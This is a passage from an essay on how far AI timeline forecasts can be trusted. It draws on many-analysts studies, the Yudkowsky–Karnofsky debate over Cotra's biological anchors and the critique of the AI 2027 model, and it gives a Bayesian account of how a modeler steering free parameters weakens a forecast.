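The full range exaggerates the disagreement. The estimate of 2.93 had an uncertainty range of 0.11 to 78.66, which makes it almost uninformative. Without the lowest estimate and the two highest, the other 26 fall between 0.96 and 1.71. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, attribute most of the remaining spread to an unclear question that teams interpreted differently. When they reanalyzed the data with a precise question, the results varied only within a narrow range.

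Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, in which 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams had to submit their plans before running their models and were promised authorship whatever they found, but they still disagreed. About a quarter of the 1,253 estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and most of the rest could not be told apart from zero. Of the 89 conclusions that teams submitted, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data.

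The organizers recorded 107 common decisions that teams had made, and these explained less than 3% of the variation in the estimates. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the study had really tested several hypotheses, since teams could choose between measures of immigration and among six kinds of social policy. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that researchers often start with a hypothesis and data that look suitable for testing it, and that the study was meant to reproduce that situation.

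Both sides can be right. For timeline models, an advance plan stops a team from changing its method after seeing the result, but different teams can still choose different methods. A vague milestone such as "transformative AI" would add disagreement unrelated to AI progress.

Researchers still disagree about whether the teams' beliefs affected their results. Breznau and colleagues found no sign that they did. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the same study and reported that teams who favored immigration found more positive effects than teams who opposed it. Five design decisions accounted for about two thirds of the difference. They argued that the original analysis had hidden the bias by controlling for those decisions, even though a team's views would influence its result through them.

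Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, replied that the result depended on a coding error that effectively excluded four teams. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 specifications and found the effect only in the original and two close variants. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusion.

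The reasoning about controls is good, but a result that appears in only three of 84 specifications is weak evidence. These studies show that honest analysts can reach very different results, but they don't firmly show that analysts steer toward what they already believe. Similarly, a wide range of timeline forecasts does not by itself show that the builders' intuitions caused the differences.

To apply the method to AI timelines, an organizer would define one milestone precisely, such as the point when a leading AI company could stop employing human coders without slowing down. She would give every team the same measurements and collect their equations before any of them calculated a date. The differences between teams would show how much uncertainty a single team's forecast leaves out. If each team's forecast has a standard deviation of four years, and the teams' central dates have a standard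 deviation of five, a reader with no reason to prefer one team would weight them equally and get a standard deviation of √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4 years.

No one has done this for AI timelines. Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch used the same equations with different inputs, while Kwa wrote new equations but took many of his inputs from other people's models. The soccer study took 20 months, and the AI Futures Project now revises its forecasts every few months, so the measurements would be out of date before the teams finished. The teams could also share a mistake, especially if all their members already work on AI timelines.

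For researchers who lack the resources for many teams, the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* passes on the suggestion to run every defensible version of an analysis and report all the results. A timeline modeler with three candidate curves, four growth rates and five requirements would publish 60 dates instead of one, but she would still decide which versions are defensible. When Breznau and colleagues tried this with 2,304 simulated analyses, 23 known decisions explained about 16% of the variation. That was far more than the 107 decisions explained among real teams, which had differed in ways that the simulation left out.

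## Deciding how much weight a model's date deserves

Few timeline modelers have adopted these safeguards, so readers usually have to judge a date that its author could have adjusted to fit their intuitions. Critics and forecasters disagree widely about how much weight such a date deserves. Yudkowsky thinks readers should give Cotra's date none. Karnofsky thinks her report helps to rule out extreme views but can't identify a specific year. The AI Futures Project's forecasters defend publishing a flawed model when nobody has a better one, and some of their readers defend acting on it.

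### Yudkowsky's case for ignoring the estimate

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue in which he debates Moravec, then an anonymous forecaster, and finally a character called OpenPhil, who speaks for Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky wrote OpenPhil's lines, so they are only his guess at what the foundation would say.

Yudkowsky says a forecaster would need to know three things to date human-level AI: how much computation is available, how much researchers understand about building minds, and how much computation an AI needs at each level of understanding. Forecasters can graph only the first, and not knowing either of the others is enough to make the date unreliable. He compares this to his joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could predict when the disaster would happen without knowing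 the IQ needed today.

Cotra used the brain to estimate the missing requirement. Yudkowsky answers that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about it.

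Yudkowsky adds that these estimates tend to be too high, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation. Around 2006, somebody calculated that repeating evolution would take about 10⁴³ operations. Researchers later got much further with gradient descent, which improves a network through many small corrections and needs far fewer operations. Yudkowsky expected the builders of advanced AI to find a method that takes less computation than training a brain-sized network, "via some route that you don't know how to take".

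Yudkowsky's last argument is from the track record of such forecasts. Moravec and Kurzweil had already tried the same method, and Cotra's median put AI about thirty years away, as forecasters had long been doing. When OpenPhil mentions the model's allowance for algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky says he had been wondering what "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let it hit thirty years so exactly. He gives little credit for wide ranges or multiple anchors, since "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you".

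Yudkowsky's argument about methods that need less compute doesn't fit well with the rest of his case. If Cotra's date is probably too late, readers can still infer from it that AI should arrive earlier. OpenPhil makes this objection in the dialogue, and Yudkowsky grants that it has some merit. He then separates two claims, that her method reveals very little about the date and that her dates are too late, which he believes for other reasons. Anyone who accepts that her method is uninformative needs those other reasons to expect AI before 2050.

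He also doubted that Cotra's route would work at all. He suspected that an AI built like GPT-3 and scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. AI has since gone far beyond that, largely by building on the same methods. Astral Codex Ten still credits him for reasoning that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, because either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones before 2050.

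*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) goes further and argues that the kind of change Yudkowsky expected happened when companies began letting AIs think for longer before answering. One reader replied that longer thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it has contributed much less than larger training runs. If a change of this size counts, a prediction that one would happen within thirty years was unlikely to be wrong.

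Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress. A halving time of two to three years implies that methods became only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone with 50 times the computation should therefore have been able to match the AI of 2021 using the methods of 2006, which he found absurd. Cotra replied in the comments that her requirement for a given year already allows a large team a few years of research and an enormous budget. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, several years early with significantly more computation, but she wasn't sure how much more. Her definition answers his objection but makes the requirement hard to check, because nobody runs projects like that.

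Carl Shulman, another commenter, defended the focus on computation. He argued that it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of AI researchers has grown by only a few, so it is likely to explain more of the progress. A comparison of chess programs in the same discussion partly supports him. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of a thousand. But no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 software up to 2015's standard. Computation therefore looks like the main cause of progress toward a level that existing methods can reach, but Yudkowsky doubted that existing methods could reach human level.

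### Thirty years away, whenever anyone asks

Charles Platt observed that forecasters always put AI thirty years off, which Yudkowsky calls Platt's law. Kokotajlo, commenting on the dialogue, took this pattern as evidence that unstated biases had driven Cotra's choice of inputs. If people find thirty years a comfortable answer, a modeler with many free choices may settle on inputs that produce it.

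The law is only roughly true. Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and found that it predicted a wait of more than thirty years for a report written in 2020. When he dropped forecasts of dates after 2100, the median wait was 25 years. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, thinks Yudkowsky exaggerated how precise the law is and how closely Cotra matched it. Karnofsky's own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15 years.

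He also argues that "a few decades" was a good answer for much of this period. If transformative AI arrives between 2025 and 2060, a forecaster who gave that answer in 1990 did better than the many people who thought such AI wasn't worth considering. That is a fair defense of the forecasters, but it doesn't show that their calculations helped, because someone who said "a few decades" out of habit would have done equally well.

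Another test of Platt's law is whether forecasters push their dates back by a year every year, as someone who always says thirty years would. Moravec's dates did recede, from 1988 in his first forecast to 2038 in his last. Cotra's forecast shortened from about thirty years in 2020 to eighteen in 2022, and Kokotajlo's had already fallen to ten years by the end of 2020. Habit may have influenced Cotra's first date, but it can't explain why she later moved it closer.

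In the dialogue, OpenPhil says that Cotra's report tries to show that her method would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years. If so, the thirty-year gap between her report and that date would be a coincidence of when she wrote. But a fixed date is easy to get when a model assumes constant growth. Suppose advanced AI needs 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, the largest training run in 2020 uses 10²³ FLOP, and effective compute always grows fivefold a year. The date is then late 2035. If the forecast starts from 2010 instead, effective compute is about ten million times smaller and the wait is ten years longer, so the date is still late 2035.

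A real test would use only what people knew in the earlier year, including their estimates of the computing power required and of future spending. Karnofsky writes that similar estimates around 1990 wouldn't have made much sense because people didn't have enough information, and he doesn't claim that Cotra's method would have passed such a test. Yudkowsky's suspicion of these tests is reasonable, since anyone looking back can choose the trends that happened to continue.

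### Using the report to bound the date

Karnofsky's main reply is that Yudkowsky attacks an assumption Cotra didn't make. She estimated when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous network, without claiming that they would build it that way. She reasoned that by then somebody would probably have used that method or a cheaper one. A new method would make AI arrive earlier than the model's date, but the calculation would still be relevant.

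He had already set out this reading in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. There he conceded that anyone was unlikely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training Cotra described, and that data, training tasks or research could delay it even when computation was plentiful. He used her report to decide which probabilities he could take seriously. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the results Cotra got from her own conservative and aggressive inputs, which are useful for comparison.

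| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with | Cotra's conservative and aggressive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | 2% and 45% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | n/a |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | 60% and 90% |

His figure for 2060 relied heavily on judgment. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then, which he would normally translate into a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thought the burden of proof lay with people who predict such a large change.

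The bounding argument supports an upper bound on AI's arrival date much better than a lower bound. If a known route works and becomes affordable in a certain year, AI should arrive by about then. Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, so her date was too late, but a late upper bound can still be true. Her calculation supported a lower bound much less well because a cheaper route could always turn up first. Yet Karnofsky also had little sympathy for estimates that put the chance of AI by 2036 above 50%. Many forecasters now give such estimates, and his limit looks too strict. He based it more on his view of the burden of proof and the number of uncertain things that would have to go right than on the cost of Cotra's route.

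Even the upper bound holds only if the route works. One reader of his reply to Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 could learn from text people had already written, while nobody knew what data would teach an AI the hardest jobs. Another answered that money can buy most kinds of data. A company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to hire 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build training tasks. This is plausible for tasks that people know how to set and grade, but the first reader doubted that the hardest jobs are of this kind.

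Karnofsky also answers the comparison with 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if there were no better measure and if AIs had improved steadily as they used more power, had started to match insects at about an insect's power, and were approaching the brain's. He thinks computation roughly meets these conditions. That makes it a better measure than power, but steady improvement is mainly evidence that more computation helps. It is little evidence of whether human-level ability arrives at the brain's level of computation, or a thousand times above or below it.

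*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical of the anchors. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. That doesn't work if one of the guesses is unrelated to reality, and averaging several such guesses doesn't help. The essay compares Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming and 10% to the arrival of generous aliens. Those two might cancel out, but a prime minister would still worry about the other 80% of the forecast.

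The comparison counts against the evolution anchor, the focus of most of the essay's objections. Karnofsky argues that people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so the total amount evolution used is a relevant ceiling even if it is a poor central estimate. But the essay is right that spreading weight over many anchors only helps if most of them have some bearing on AI.

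### Whether a flawed model is better than none

The same argument returned in 2025 over the *AI 2027* timelines model. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) raised technical objections and also complained of people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". Titotal wanted a model to have strong conceptual justification or a good fit with existing data before anyone based decisions on it, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

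Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, said that nobody could yet validate every part of a timelines model without leaving out important factors. He called theirs the "least bad" model available. Publishing it let readers see where the *AI 2027* date came from and gave other forecasters something to improve on. Titotal's critique is good evidence for this defense because it relied on the published code.

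Forecasters have a reason to publish the least bad model, but readers still have to decide how far to believe it. One reader told Lifland that the technical details looked like free parameters tuned to the forecasters' intuitions. The reader respected those intuitions and gave them some weight, but considered them very different evidence from a simple trend that the forecasters expected to continue. Lifland answered that he had tried not to tune the inputs to his beliefs, "though I of course probably implicitly did to some extent". He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

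A participant in another discussion of the critique argued that a bad formal model can be worse than none. Their examples were the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper that politicians used to justify spending cuts in Europe before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Someone else replied that people without a formal model still rely on intuition, which isn't necessarily better.

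Both can be right, because the harm comes from giving a model too much weight. A reader who knows that a model is uninformative can ignore it and lose nothing. One who starts at 50% and wrongly treats the model as having a likelihood ratio of two will move to 67%. Yudkowsky thinks long reports make this mistake more likely, because careful caveats and alternative calculations make a number seem more reliable than it is. Karnofsky says that Open Philanthropy published Cotra's report as a draft, in several online documents, and never presented it as more than that.

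One published reply to titotal defends acting on flawed models. Its author points out that carrying on as before is also a bet, and that most people do almost nothing about AI. Saving a little less or leaving a degree to work on AI safety can be a reasonable hedge. In AI policy, there may be no plan that works for every timeline. Someone who expects AI within a few years might join the current government, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade gaining expertise, and a compromise could work poorly on either timeline. When people have to choose between such different plans, even weak evidence about the date can be useful.

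This is a good argument for using weak evidence, but it applies only if the model provides some evidence. If the model's date only repeats what its author believed, readers who have already allowed for the author's opinion should not change their estimates further. The essay also grants that acting too early could do more harm than acting too late in policy work, where a false alarm may damage people's credibility. Lifland agreed that people should mostly avoid plans that would backfire if AI came late, but he thought it was hard to choose a robust plan without at least a rough idea of how likely each date was.

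### How much steering weakens a result

Suppose an author expects advanced AI before 2040, and readers have already taken her opinion into account when she publishes a model. If she built the model without steering it toward her view, it predicts a date before 2040 with probability 0.8 if advanced AI will arrive by then and 0.4 if it won't, so this prediction has a likelihood ratio of two. If she steered it, she kept adjusting her free choices until it predicted a date before 2040, regardless of when advanced AI will arrive.

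Readers can't tell which kind of model they have, but they may have an idea of how common steering is. If a share s of such models are steered, the likelihood ratio of "before 2040" is

(s + (1 − s) × 0.8) ÷ (s + (1 − s) × 0.4).

A result of "after 2040" can only come from an unsteered model. Its probability is (1 − s) × 0.2 if AI arrives before 2040 and (1 − s) × 0.6 if it arrives later. The (1 − s) cancels, leaving a ratio of one to three.

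| Share of models steered | Ratio for "before 2040" | Even odds become | Ratio for "after 2040" | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 67% | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 61% | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 56% | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 53% | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| All | 1 | 50% | Never occurs | n/a |

Steering therefore makes a result less informative when it matches its author's intuitions. Results that clash with those intuitions become rarer but stay as informative as before, because a reader who sees one can conclude that its author didn't steer, even if many others do. So Kokotajlo's acceptance of a model that clashed with his intuitions deserves more attention than if the model had confirmed them.

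The weaker ratio can change a decision. A reader might be choosing between two careers, one suited to early AI and one to late AI. She values the early-AI career at 10 if AI arrives before 2040 and 2 if it doesn't, and the late-AI career at 4 and 6 in the same two cases. The early-AI career is the better choice if she puts the chance of AI before 2040 above 40%. If she starts at 30% and no models are steered, a model's answer of "before 2040" raises her estimate to 46%, and she should choose the early-AI career. If half of them are steered, the same answer raises it to only 36%, and she should keep to the late-AI career.

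Real cases are more complicated than the calculation. Authors may steer away from the date they expect, perhaps to look cautious or to avoid startling anyone. If 20% of models are steered toward "after 2040" and the rest are honest, a result of "after 2040" favors late AI by less than two to one instead of three to one. Someone else's expectation may also matter more than the author's. A comment on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* suggests that a large organization will tend to assign a report to someone who will sincerely reach a conclusion the organization doesn't find shocking, in which case the date could surprise its author and still be the one the sponsor wanted.

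The April 2025 model's early dates surprised Lifland but were close to what his colleague Kokotajlo already expected. Readers should probably give those dates more weight than if Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs, but less than if the two had never met.

An unsteered model can also be wrong, and the April model's dates surprised Lifland partly because of the bug in its uplift curve. The 0.8 and 0.4 in the calculation describe how accurate an unsteered model is, which nobody has measured for any timeline model. If an unsteered model gives a date before 2040 with probability 0.6 when AI does arrive by then and 0.5 when it doesn't, the ratio is only 1.2 before any discount for steering. A surprising late date from that model would also be weak evidence, favoring late AI by only 1.25 to one.

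Steering is usually a matter of degree. An author who expects 2032 might nudge a result of 2045 down to 2041, so a published date after 2040 can still have been steered. Because she moved the result toward her own view, the published date probably understates the gap between that view and the date her original inputs produced.

### Uses that don't depend on the date

A model can be worth building even if its date adds nothing to the author's opinion. Writing down the equations exposes mistakes that would stay hidden in a verbal argument. The AI Futures Project's forecasters were assuming that software research never gets harder, and they didn't know it until they saw it in a formula. Finding the mistake improved their forecast, but it was also a reason to trust the old one less.

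Models also help people find out where they disagree. Hobbhahn and Cotra could trace a sixteen-year difference to a handful of inputs and look for data on each. This works only for people who accept the model's equations. Yudkowsky couldn't have expressed his disagreement by changing cells in Cotra's spreadsheet, because he rejected the idea that the brain is useful evidence about the compute requirement. Karnofsky writes that Cotra's report gives people whose short timelines come from other sources no positive reason to change their minds, though it does help counter some short-timeline arguments that rely on the brain.

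A model may be valuable as an explanation of what its author thinks precisely because the author fitted it to existing beliefs. One commenter described the *AI 2027* models as a check that the forecasters' picture of the future didn't contradict reasonable assumptions about growth. On that account, readers can use the model to learn whether the authors' beliefs are consistent. If the authors publish a different date from the model's, the explanation is incomplete unless they say what they changed and why.

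Sometimes it is most useful to publish a model without a date. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* recalled being assigned in 2015 to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon fiber in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The commenter explained this in the introduction, gave no estimate, and spent the rest of the report on a flowchart of how the market might develop and what to do in each case.
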